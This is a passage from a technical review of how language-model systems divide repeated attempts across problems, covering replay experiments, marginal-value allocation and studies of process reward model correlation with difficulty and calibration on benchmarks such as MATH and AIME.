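How much this matters in practice depends on the mix of problems. Bae examined this by replaying attempts that other researchers had released between 2023 and 2025. The largest collection contains 10,000 attempts per problem, enough to measure most pass rates closely. Bae gave each rule these pass rates, so errors in estimating difficulty could not affect the comparison. Every rule allocated an average of 16 attempts per problem, with at least one for each, and could not stop early when an attempt succeeded.

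Bae scored each rule by the share of the attainable gain it captured. An equal split scores 0%, the greedy allocation scores 100%, and a rule that does worse than an equal split gets a negative score. The 45% above is on the same scale. The target formula used a 95% target and the highest cap the budget allowed. The tiers divided attempts among the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of the problems in the ratio 21:30:45.

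| Benchmark and solver | Mean pass rate | Attainable gain in coverage (points) | Target formula | In proportion to 1 − p | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
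| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% | 28% |

CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The four MATH rows are the most informative because the benchmark stays the same while the solver improves. Across those rows, the attainable gain stays between 6 and 8 points, but the share of it that the target formula achieves rises from zero to about three-quarters. On GSM8K, the formula achieves nearly all of the attainable gain, but that gain is small.

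The arithmetic of the rules explains the failures at the top of the table. With a 95% target, the formula gives more than 16 attempts to any problem with a pass rate below about 17%. If nearly all the problems are that hard, nearly all of them reach the cap, and the result is close to an equal split. Allocating attempts in proportion to 1 − p also gives a nearly equal split, since pass rates of 1% and 5% give weights of 0.99 and 0.95. The tiers do worse because they move attempts toward problems that the solver almost never gets right. Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, failed every stored attempt on 64% of its MATH problems. The greedy allocation gains its 8.4 points by concentrating attempts on the few problems that model can sometimes solve.

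Every rule had the true pass rates, so better verifier scores would not have fixed any of them. The fault is in how the rules turn difficulty into a number of attempts. Bae also ran tests with noisy estimates and faulty verifiers, which raise separate problems.

The replay covers mathematics, code and formal proofs, where answers are either right or wrong. Some samples come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the rest come from open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The exact percentages may not carry over to stronger models, but the pattern probably will. It follows from the formula for marginal value and depends on how the pass rates compare with the budget, not on which model produced them.

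### How common the rule is, and when it works

Bae counts at least 13 papers that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. The count comes from a survey of 221 papers, which automated screening selected from 3,016 records. Those records came from one keyword search and from papers that cite ten earlier works on adaptive computation. Language models coded each surveyed paper using a fixed set of questions, such as what the method varies and which inputs get more of it.

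A paper counted if its method varied the number of repeated attempts, gave more attempts to harder inputs across the whole range of difficulty, and had no way to cut back on hopeless ones. The paper also had to compare the method with a uniform or fixed allocation. The first pass flagged 33 candidates, and 19 remained after a rereading of the full texts. A final check against each condition confirmed 13, rejected two and left four as borderline.

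A second coder, who had not seen the first results, coded 50 of the papers and agreed with the original coding on 41, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Language models also proposed the verdicts in the final check, and Bae then reviewed them. He treats the count of 13 as an approximate lower bound, and it is weak evidence of how common the practice is across the field. Of the 46 papers that vary the number of attempts and state a direction, the unverified first pass put 32 in the "harder gets more" group. The other 14 did not consistently favor either extreme.

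Bae also looked, less systematically, at twelve other fields that divide repeated attempts or measurements. The fields that build on classical allocation theory, such as survey sampling and logic solver design, allocate by marginal value and set hopeless cases aside. He doesn't claim to know why much of the work on language models uses a different approach.

The best defense of the 13 papers is that their budgets were often large enough to make the rule nearly optimal. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average pass rate gives the number of correct attempts a typical problem would get under an equal split. In the replay, the target formula captured at least half of the attainable gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No workload had a product between 1.5 and 4. Bae could estimate the product for eight of the surveyed papers, and in five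 of them it was about 4 to 17 in the easier experiments.

In Park and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, the product is between 9 and 15 for all six solvers, so their rule was probably close to the best available. On the AIME, a much harder American competition, the product falls as low as 0.3 for the weakest solver, so the rule's good results on MATH-500 are no evidence that it suits the AIME. An average can also mislead, as Bae acknowledges, because it can be high even when there is a large group of problems that the solver can't do.

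Another defense is that some systems, including LATTS and SAT, already give up on hopeless cases. Bae's definition excludes such methods, so his criticism doesn't apply to them. But giving up requires a way to tell a problem with a 1% pass rate from an impossible one. A few failed attempts aren't enough, since 16 attempts at a problem with a 1% pass rate will all fail about 85% of the time.

A hard problem may also need a different kind of attempt. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), one of the 13 papers, describes a system that drops each question once it has a correct answer and keeps sampling the rest. The paper argues that more samples from the same prompt are unlikely to solve the remaining questions, so the system puts solutions to similar questions in the prompt. In the terms used here, the aim is to raise p instead of k.

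That is a sensible response to a low pass rate, but one of the paper's demonstrations is weak. On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, eight samples per question achieved 87.9% coverage with the added examples and 85.9% with a fixed prompt. Coverage after eight tries is almost meaningless on this test, because each question has four answer options and eight random guesses would achieve 90%.

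### Predicting the gain instead of the difficulty

A system can predict marginal value directly. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained small predictors to do this from the question alone. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the predictor estimates p, and the system uses it to calculate the marginal value, p(1 − p)^k. The greedy procedure then distributes the budget over a batch of questions. On mathematics and code, the system can give a question no attempts and return a default answer such as "I don't know".

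On mathematics problems with Mathstral-7B as the solver, this allocation matched the success rate of an equal split with 25–50% fewer samples once the average budget reached eight samples per question. A perfect checker chose among the answers, so the result shows the benefit of better allocation when the verifier makes no errors.

Code was harder than mathematics. The solver, a 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, failed every attempt on half the problems, compared with 5% in mathematics. The greedy version did worse than an equal split at large budgets, which Damani and colleagues trace to small prediction errors on impossible problems. If the predictor gives such a problem a 1% chance of success per attempt, the estimated gain from another attempt barely declines. The 51st attempt still appears to add 0.0061 to the chance of solving it, more than the 12th attempt adds for a problem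 with a true pass rate of 30%. The greedy version therefore spends a large share of the budget on the impossible problem. A second version grouped problems by predicted gain and gave every problem in a group the same number of attempts. This put the impossible problems together with other very hard ones, where the average gain was low, and the method beat the equal split at every budget.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same calculation, applying the greedy rule to predicted success probabilities. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) also uses it. The method draws a sample or two for every question, estimates p from the solver's uncertainty, and then distributes the remaining samples by marginal value. According to the paper, extra attempts usually achieve less than p(1 − p)^k implies, because attempts at the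 same question often share a mistaken line of reasoning and so are not independent. The method therefore uses the formula only to rank questions, not to predict how many it will solve.

A larger problem arises when the system has no verifier and picks its answer by majority vote. Extra attempts never reduce coverage, but they can make the vote less accurate. Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time on a question and its wrong answers all agree. A vote among 11 attempts is then right only 8% of the time. Real wrong answers are usually more scattered, so voting can succeed at lower pass rates than this example suggests. Even so, as the budget grows, an allocation based on coverage will give more and more attempts to hard questions where they no longer help the vote. The right number of attempts therefore depends on how the system chooses its final answer as well as on p.

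Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this mismatch by measuring the accuracy of the vote itself. For each training question they estimate accuracy with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples, then choose the number that maximizes

accuracy − λ × cost,

where λ acts as a price for computation. They adjust the price until the average cost matches the budget. Questions that the solver answers reliably get one sample, and so do those on which voting never helps. The larger budgets go to questions whose accuracy rises steeply with more votes. A small classifier then learns to predict these choices from cheap features of a question, such as its length and wording.

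The paper's largest reported improvement is a 12.8% relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 MATH questions, where accuracy rose from 49.1% with an equal allocation to 55.4% with the learned one. But the learned allocation used an average of 2.58 samples per question, while the equal one used two. Voting over two samples is also no more accurate than using one, because the system picks at random when they disagree. A stronger baseline, which assigned the different budgets at random and used 2.98 samples on average, reached 51.5%. The learned allocation still beat it by almost four points with fewer samples, so the benefit is real but smaller than 12.8%.

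Allocating by marginal value can still leave some of the budget for the hardest problems. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a difficulty predictor alongside the solver and used it to divide attempts at test time. Every question received a tenth of the average budget, and the rest of the budget went to questions within a band of predicted difficulty, chosen to exclude both the easy questions and the probably unsolvable ones. Across their tests, the method reduced computation by up to 36.4% with no loss of performance.

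But when Qu and colleagues tuned the band on a few small budgets, it usually included the hardest questions. On MATH-500 it covered the hardest 60%. The theory predicts this for a strong solver. Their two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, answered 88% and 93% of MATH-500 correctly at the first attempt, so little computation could be wasted on questions they had no chance of solving.

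## Correlation studies: do scores track difficulty across problems?

Bae's replay used true pass rates, but a deployed system needs a substitute, such as a verifier's scores. The simplest test is to score solutions to many problems and compare the scores with an independent measure of each problem's difficulty. Four studies have done something like this for mathematics. One compared the scores with the solver's pass rate, one with difficulty levels that people assigned, and two with whether the solver's answer was right.

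### Sorting problems by 2,048 scores each

The practice of estimating difficulty from verifier scores largely began with Snell and colleagues. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to draw 2,048 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, then sorted the problems by pass rate into five equal bins. They call these oracle bins because making them requires the right answers. To make a second set of bins without the answers, they averaged the PRM's last-step scores over the same solutions to each problem and divided the problems into fifths by that average.

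These are close to ideal conditions for a verifier. The PRM was trained to predict this solver's own success, as estimated from 16 continuations per step. Averaging its scores over 2,048 solutions removes nearly all the random error. Even if every score were either 0 or 1, the standard error of the average would be at most 0.011. But averaging can't remove an error that recurs across solutions to the same problem, such as a high score for a plausible wrong answer.

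Snell and colleagues gave every problem the same budget and used its difficulty bin to decide how to spend it. In one experiment, they chose between best-of-N and several kinds of search guided by the PRM. In the other, they chose how to divide the budget between fresh attempts and successive revisions of earlier ones. For each bin, they found the method that worked best on half of the problems and measured its accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. This two-fold cross-validation stops a method from looking good only because it suited the problems used to select it.

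With oracle bins, the best method depended on difficulty. As the budget grew, beam search lowered accuracy on the two easiest bins, but it consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth. No method made much progress on the hardest bin. The predicted bins showed similar trends. With either set of bins, choosing the search method by bin nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N while using 16 solutions per problem instead of 64. At larger budgets, accuracy kept improving with the oracle bins, but some of the benefit disappeared with the predicted bins. In the revision experiment, choosing the strategy by bin beat best-of-N with a quarter of the samples (64 instead of 256), again with either set of bins.

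Snell and colleagues describe the two accuracy curves as largely overlapping. This is encouraging, but the curves could overlap almost perfectly even if about a third of the problems were in the wrong bin, because a misplaced problem may still get the same method. Suppose the two easiest bins use best-of-N and the other three use beam search, and that sorting by verifier score swaps 20 problems from one side with 20 from the other at each of the four boundaries between bins. Then 160 of the 500 problems (32%) are in the wrong bin, but only the 40 (8%) that crossed between the second and third bins get a different method.

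The result therefore supports using averaged scores to make a coarse choice between methods. Setting the number of attempts requires finer distinctions, especially among the hardest problems. Problems with pass rates of 1% and 5% might well fall in the same bin, but the target formula assigns about five times as many attempts to the first as to the second.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which far exceeds the savings. Going from 64 solutions to 16 saves 48 per problem, but assigning each problem to a difficulty bin took 2,048, about 43 times as many. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is extremely compute-intensive and say they ignored the computation mainly for simplicity. They suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question, as Damani and colleagues did, or using the same samples both to estimate difficulty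 and to search for an answer.

Reusing samples helps only if a few are enough to estimate difficulty. For a problem with a 30% pass rate and a verifier that recognizes right answers perfectly, the estimated pass rate would typically be off by 11 percentage points with 16 samples and by 23 with four. Real verifiers add their own errors. The published bins all rest on 2,048 samples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the sorting would work on a realistic budget.

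### Average scores at each human level

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models*, compared PRM scores with MATH-500's difficulty levels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a solution to each problem, then had five rounds to revise its steps. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels scored the steps, and a revised step replaced the old one only if it scored higher. For each round, Chang and colleagues added up each solution's step scores and averaged the sums over the problems at each level.

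They report a linear correlation between the average sum and the level, and conclude that PRM scores can predict a problem's difficulty. A system could then avoid revising solutions to problems that are too easy or too hard to benefit. However, they don't give a coefficient or say whether the sums rise or fall as problems get harder.

A sum of scores also depends on the number of steps, so the direction of its correlation with difficulty matters. A sum that rises with difficulty could mostly reflect the number of steps, which a system can count without a verifier. A falling sum would be better evidence that the scores themselves track difficulty, since additional steps would probably push the sum up.

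The revision rule also biases the surviving scores upward, because it keeps a new step only when the score goes up. The bias is larger for solutions that went through many revisions, so if harder problems get more revisions, the rule will shrink any score gap between easy and hard problems.

A more general weakness is that scores averaged by difficulty level can correlate strongly with difficulty even when individual scores predict it poorly. Suppose the average score falls from 0.70 at level 1 to 0.54 at level 5, in equal steps of 0.04, and scores within each level have a standard deviation of 0.16. With 100 problems per level, the five averages would have a correlation with difficulty of about −0.96, but the correlation across individual problems would be only −0.33. In a random pair of problems from levels 1 and 5, the level 5 problem would have the higher score about a quarter of the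 time. The correlation across individual problems matters more for adaptive computation, because the system has to decide how much computation to give each problem.

The correlations in *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) are much closer to the individual figure in this example than to the averaged one. The paper tests a score that comes from a language model rather than a verifier. On MATH-500, the score's correlation with difficulty was 0.36 when the model read only the problem and 0.44 when it scored the reference solution. The mean correlation also varied by scoring model, and was 0.52 for a Llama model, 0.43 for the strongest model tested and 0.27 for the weakest. These results show that a score can have a real association with human difficulty levels and still leave most of the variation between problems unexplained, though they don't show how well a PRM would do.

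Human levels are also an imperfect target. Snell and colleagues found that bins based on the solver's pass rate were better than the MATH levels at predicting which methods would help. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AdaptMI*, a study of which worked examples to include in a solver's prompt. They sorted MATH questions by whether Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could solve them in one, two, four or eight attempts, or not at all. Choosing examples that demonstrate a question's required skills lowered accuracy on the two easiest groups and raised it on the other three. When they sorted the same questions by human level, the pattern almost vanished.

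The mismatch can be larger outside mathematics benchmarks. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese exams by students' average mark and by each model's mark. The rank correlations were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.35 for three open models and ranged from −0.14 to 0.22 for five closed models. None was statistically significant. With only 18 exams, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the study could have missed a moderate relation, although the paper argues that sample size doesn't explain the result.

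### Labels from a single solution

AdaptMI has to decide which questions are difficult for the solver, because the skill-based examples help on difficult questions and do harm on easy ones. It makes this decision from a single solution. The solver answers each question once, always choosing the likeliest next piece of text, and an 8-billion-parameter PRM scores the steps. AdaptMI labels the question difficult if any of these conditions holds:

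- the last step scores 0.85 or less
- the average score of all the steps is 0.85 or less
- any earlier step scores 0.7 or less.

The same team used this rule in STAT, a method for choosing training data that targets a model's weaknesses. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of MATH questions the rule labeled difficult for each solver closely mirrors the solver's accuracy, although the rule never uses the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share was 30% in algebra, 76% in intermediate algebra and 52% overall, and the model answered 44% of the questions wrong. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered 74% wrong, the share was between 90% and 99% in five of the seven subjects. The rule ranked these two solvers correctly but labeled too many questions difficult for both.

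Even if the two shares matched exactly, the rule might have picked the wrong questions. If a solver gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and the rule labels 50 difficult, they might be the same 50 or the other 50. Tossing a coin for each question would also label about 50 difficult, and about half of all its labels would be wrong. Matching shares can only show that the rule's overall strictness is about right, which a designer can adjust by moving the thresholds.

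Both papers also compare the labels with individual answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, 70% of the questions labeled difficult had wrong answers, and the rule labeled 92% of all wrongly answered questions difficult. He and colleagues also give the accuracy of three solvers on the two groups of questions. The table adds two figures calculated from theirs: the share of questions labeled difficult, and the share of labels that match the outcome ("difficult" for a wrong answer and "easy" for a right one).

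| Solver | Accuracy on all questions | Labeled difficult | Accuracy on "difficult" questions | Accuracy on "easy" questions | Labels that match the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 52.8% | 62% | 29.8% | 90.2% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.6% | 52% | 42.9% | 92.4% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 61% | 60.7% | 96.2% | 62% |

The "easy" label is reliable for all three solvers. The "difficult" label gets less reliable as the solver improves, and the largest solver correctly answered most of the questions labeled difficult for it. Labeling every question easy would have matched that solver's outcomes 75% of the time, compared with 62% for the rule. The share of questions labeled difficult is almost the same for the smallest and largest solvers, although their accuracy differs by 22 points.

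The thresholds may be part of the reason, since He and colleagues checked them on the 1.5-billion-parameter solver and then used them for every model. The PRM may also give unduly low scores to solutions written in the larger model's style. Either way, a threshold that works for one solver can be much too strict for another, even within the same model family and on the same benchmark.

False "difficult" labels do little damage in AdaptMI, where at worst they lead to a less suitable set of examples in the prompt. They would do more damage in a system that gave extra attempts to questions labeled difficult. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, about 60% of the extra attempts would go to questions it had already answered correctly.

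Like the bins in Snell and colleagues' experiment, STAT can be useful without accurate labels for individual questions. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on data chosen with 15 combinations of thresholds, between 62% and 79% of the "difficult" labels were correct, depending on the combination. The trained model's accuracy stayed between 55.1% and 56.4%, up from 52.8% without any such data.

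Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes about difficulty. He and colleagues note that the rule also catches right answers with flawed reasoning, and a solver can get a hard question right by luck. A more basic problem is that even a verifier that matched the outcome of every attempt would sometimes misjudge difficulty from a single one. It would label the class-average problem difficult on the 6.5% of attempts that fail, and a problem with a 30% pass rate easy on three attempts out of ten.

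### Is the verifier adding anything?

A verifier score's correlation with difficulty is more impressive if simpler signals don't correlate as well. For STAT, He and colleagues tried two rules that don't use a verifier. The first had the solver answer each question five times and labeled the question difficult if no two answers agreed. This label matched the outcome for 79.8% of questions, slightly better than the PRM's 78.0%. The second labeled a question difficult if the solver's responses averaged at least 800 words, and it matched the outcome for 74.2%.

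The PRM needs only one solution, so it still uses fewer samples than the rule based on agreement, but length alone comes within four percentage points of the PRM. Since longer solutions tend to go with harder questions, a study that reports a correlation between PRM scores and difficulty should check how strong the correlation is among solutions of similar length. This applies especially to Chang and colleagues' sums, which include length directly.

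Scoring each step separately worked better than using the same reward model to score only the whole solution. Of the questions labeled difficult, 70% had wrong answers when the rule used step scores, compared with 54% when it used whole-solution scores. Labeling every question difficult would have given about 47%.

### Harder and less familiar problems

The PRM in AdaptMI and STAT was trained on MATH and GSM8K, the main benchmarks on which the two papers use it. To check whether its labels were also accurate on other data, He and colleagues tested them on Qwen2.5-3B's answers to four sets of harder questions. They report that the labels matched the outcome for 85% to 93% of questions and describe the PRM as largely generalizable.

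These percentages need a baseline, because a solver that fails at nearly everything is easy to predict. The paper also reports the share of "difficult" labels that were correct and the share of wrong answers the rule caught. Together, these figures determine how often the solver was wrong, and therefore how well a rule that labeled every question difficult would have done.

| Benchmark | Labels that match the outcome | Match if every question is labeled difficult |
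|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| MATH² | 84.8% | about 95% |

The AMC result is good evidence that the PRM can sort competition problems by difficulty outside its training data. The solver got about half of these questions right, and the labels separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chance. The AIME results are much weaker. On AIME 2025, the rule labeled all 30 questions difficult, so it did not distinguish between them. On AIME 2024, the solver got three of 30 questions right, and the rule labeled only one of the three easy. The MATH² figure is hard to interpret because elsewhere in the paper the same solver answers 34.8% of those questions correctly, far more than these figures imply.

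When most questions in a benchmark are too hard for the solver, the useful task is to find the few on which more attempts would help. Labeling every question difficult does not identify them, even when nearly every label is right. The AIME sets are also small, so changing two or three labels would noticeably change the percentages.

Snell and colleagues' verifiers performed poorly on unfamiliar solutions as well as unfamiliar problems. They first trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, which cover solutions by a model built on GPT-4, and found it largely ineffective for PaLM 2. Even best-of-N exploited its errors. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions, but it worked less well on a version of the model fine-tuned to revise its answers, so they trained a separate verifier to select among the revisions. They suspect that both PRMs did worse because the solutions they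 scored differed from those they were trained on. The agreement between the predicted and oracle bins was therefore obtained with a verifier matched to its solver, and it may not hold for an off-the-shelf PRM.

### From whole problems to single steps

All these comparisons use measures of a whole problem or a whole solution (pass rate, MATH level or whether the answer is right), so they can't show which step was hard. Chang and colleagues nevertheless use their correlation across problems to motivate rules for when to revise or abandon a single step.

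A correlation between verifier scores and difficulty across problems doesn't show that the scores can identify which steps within a problem are hard. If a verifier gave every step of every solution the same score, equal to the solver's pass rate on the problem, its average score would correlate perfectly with difficulty across problems. But it couldn't help decide which step needs more computation, because it would give a routine substitution the same score as the trick that solves the problem.

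Testing step-level scores requires measuring the difficulty of each step separately. One way is to have the solver continue many times from the prefixes before and after the step, and compare how often it succeeds from each. This takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per prefix, an estimated success probability near one half would have a standard error of 0.05, and a single ten-step solution would require about a thousand continuations.

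## Calibration studies: where scores depart from success rates

A calibration study compares a verifier's score for each prefix with that prefix's measured success rate. The most detailed such measurements for PRMs come from Park and colleagues. They had six open solvers write eight solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and to each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The solver that wrote each prefix then continued it eight times, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer served as the prefix's success rate. The main verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

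Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of any one prefix's success probability. If the true probability is 0.5, the typical error is about 0.18. The study reports averages over many prefixes, which removes most of this noise.

### Two measures of error

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the prefixes into bins by score and find the absolute difference between the average score and the average success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of prefixes in each bin. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between each prefix's score and its success rate. Zero is the best value on both measures.

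Suppose a PRM scores ten prefixes as follows.

| Number of prefixes | Score | Success rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The six prefixes that score 0.9 have an average success rate of 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The four that score 0.3 have an average success rate of 0.3, so their gap is zero. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.094.

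The scores of the last four prefixes are each off by 0.2, but they add nothing to the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. The Brier score includes these errors. They don't cancel for a system that sets a budget for one problem at a time, so a low ECE can make a score look safer for that purpose than it is.

Park and colleagues also report a positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates. In the example it is 0.086, so overestimation accounts for 91% of the squared error. The small number of continuations adds some noise to their Brier scores, so even a PRM that returned every success probability exactly would score up to 0.03.

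### One score for six solvers

The table shows the ECE of the uncorrected scores next to each solver's accuracy on a single attempt. The two R1 models are small and were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length.

| Solver | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
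| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

Overestimation accounts for 71% to 92% of the Brier score on MATH-500, depending on the solver, and for more than 96% on AIME.

These figures also show how much of the difference in difficulty the scores miss. If scores are too high in every bin, the ECE equals the average score minus the average success rate. For R1-Qwen-7B, that puts the average score at roughly 0.65 on AIME and at no more than about 0.87 on MATH-500. Between the two benchmarks, the solver's accuracy falls by 61 percentage points while the average score falls by about 22. The score therefore reflects only about a third of the increase in difficulty. (These are approximations, because long solutions contribute more prefixes than short ones.)

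The solvers rank differently by expected calibration error (ECE) on the two benchmarks. On MATH-500, the PRM is least accurate for the weakest solver, which fails far more often than the scores imply. On AIME, every solver nearly always fails, so the ECE mostly measures how highly the PRM scores failed solutions. It gives higher scores to the stronger solvers' failures, presumably because more of the steps in them are correct.

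The low ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME doesn't mean that its scores are informative. Most of this solver's prefixes get low scores, which match its near-zero success rate, but its high scores are almost always wrong. Park and colleagues also calculated a version of ECE that gives every bin equal weight, however few prefixes it contains. On that version, this solver has the largest error of the six, 0.49, which is about what would result if scores were spread from 0 to 1 and the success rate were zero in every bin.

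Some of this overestimation arises because the PRM's labels mark whether each step is correct, not how likely the solution is to succeed. Park and colleagues also found overestimation in Math-Shepherd's PRM, which is trained on hard continuation labels rather than step correctness. Those labels also overstate the chance of success.

A more basic cause is that the PRM sees the question and the steps but not which solver wrote them. Before the first step, it must give a MATH-500 problem the same score for all six solvers, although their accuracy ranges from 23% to 80%. Its average score at that point must therefore differ from the average success rate of either the weakest or the strongest solver by at least 0.28. An average score of 0.51 would match the success rate of those two solvers' pooled attempts but would be off by about 0.29 for each solver separately.

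As a solution grows, its text gives the process reward model (PRM) some evidence of the solver's ability. A weak solver writes more wrong steps, and the PRM can lower its scores in response. But two solvers can write the same correct first step and have very different chances of reaching the right answer. The PRM has to give both prefixes the same score, so the score can't match both success rates. Better training data can't remove this error unless the PRM also receives information about the solver.

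Training on one solver's own continuations gives the PRM this information indirectly. In *PRM-BAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in a search method for models that answer questions about images. They trained one PRM on continuations by Qwen2-VL-7B and another on those by its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used each to guide the older model. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 62.3% with the matched PRM and 61.1% with the other. The difference is small, but the test measures only how well each PRM ranks candidates, not how accurate its scores are as probabilities.

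In Park and colleagues' results, a PRM called ReasonEval was fairly well calibrated before any correction but poor at choosing between solutions. When it picked the best of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy was 62.8%, below the solver's 75.6% with one attempt. The Qwen PRM, which was worse calibrated, raised accuracy to 86.4%. A verifier's success in best-of-N is therefore weak evidence that its scores measure difficulty, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that it can select the right solution.

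### Scores at the start of a solution

Averages over all prefixes don't show how the error changes as a solution progresses. Park and colleagues' experiments provide indirect evidence about the first score, which the PRM gives to the question alone. With a 99% target, their formula assigns a single sample only if the score is at least 0.99. When it used the uncorrected Qwen scores, it assigned an average of 1.04 samples per question on MATH-500 and 1.25 on AIME. Averages that low require a mean first score of at least 0.98 on MATH-500 and 0.96 on AIME.

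The six solvers' accuracy on AIME was between 0.4% and 14%, so the first score was too high by at least 0.8 on average for each solver. This error is much larger than the ECE of 0.24 to 0.51 over all prefixes. The first scores make sense if the PRM scores solutions by whether they contain mistakes, since a solution with no steps contains none. But they are useless for deciding how many solutions to sample, and they hardly distinguish AIME problems from the much easier MATH-500 problems.

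Two other papers report problems in the first few steps. In *ReARTeR*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a system that answers questions by alternating between document searches and reasoning, in up to five steps. They found that its process reward model (PRM) predicted rewards less accurately for early steps than for later ones, which they called "early-step bias" and attributed to greater randomness early in a solution.

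Randomness is only a partial explanation. It makes the final outcome hard to predict, but it doesn't by itself make an estimate of the success probability wrong. If a prefix leads to the right answer half the time, a score of 0.5 is correct, even though it doesn't help predict how any one continuation will end. Early scores are a poor guide to difficulty only if they also misestimate the success probability. That could happen because the prefix contains little evidence, or because the training labels for early steps are noisier. Sun and colleagues estimated each label from only five continuations, and the typical error of such an estimate is largest when the true success rate is near one half.

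Their remedy simulates a few more steps and moves the early score toward the later ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the solver, removing this look-ahead lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks in the comparison, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell on three of the four. These results are consistent with early scores being unreliable, but the test sets had only 125 to 500 questions each, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

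To build their training data, Hu and colleagues divided solutions into steps of 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and estimated the success rate of several candidates for each step. In a sample of 5,000 questions, success rates varied more at early steps. The PRM's training loss was also higher at those steps after one pass through the training data. They conclude that the PRM judges a solution less reliably when it has little context, so their search starts with 12 partial solutions and keeps one fewer at each step, down to a minimum of two.

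Training loss does not measure calibration, though. Its main part is cross-entropy, which stays above zero even for a perfect predictor. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.69 for a prefix with a success probability of 0.5, and 0.33 for one with a probability of 0.9. Average success rates rose as the solutions progressed, so the loss could have fallen even if the PRM had been equally accurate at every step.

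The rise comes at least partly from how Hu and colleagues collected the data, because at each step they continued from the candidate with the highest success rate. If a solver keeps whatever it writes, its average success probability stays the same from step to step, while the probabilities for individual solutions tend to spread apart until each solution ends as right or wrong. The pattern Hu and colleagues found therefore describes guided search and may not hold for solutions written without guidance.

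The evidence that early scores are less reliable is fairly good for scores based on the question alone, but only suggestive for scores of the first few steps. Unreliable early scores would be a problem for adaptive allocation because early decisions can save the most computation. Dropping a bad solution after the first of ten equal steps saves 90% of its computation, compared with 10% after the ninth. A method that fixes the number of samples in advance has to rely entirely on the question's score.

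### Right answers rejected on hard problems

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied generative verifiers, which are language models that write out their reasoning and then judge a solution correct or incorrect instead of giving it a score. They had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, solve problems and check the solutions of all 15. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models, with 64 attempts per model.

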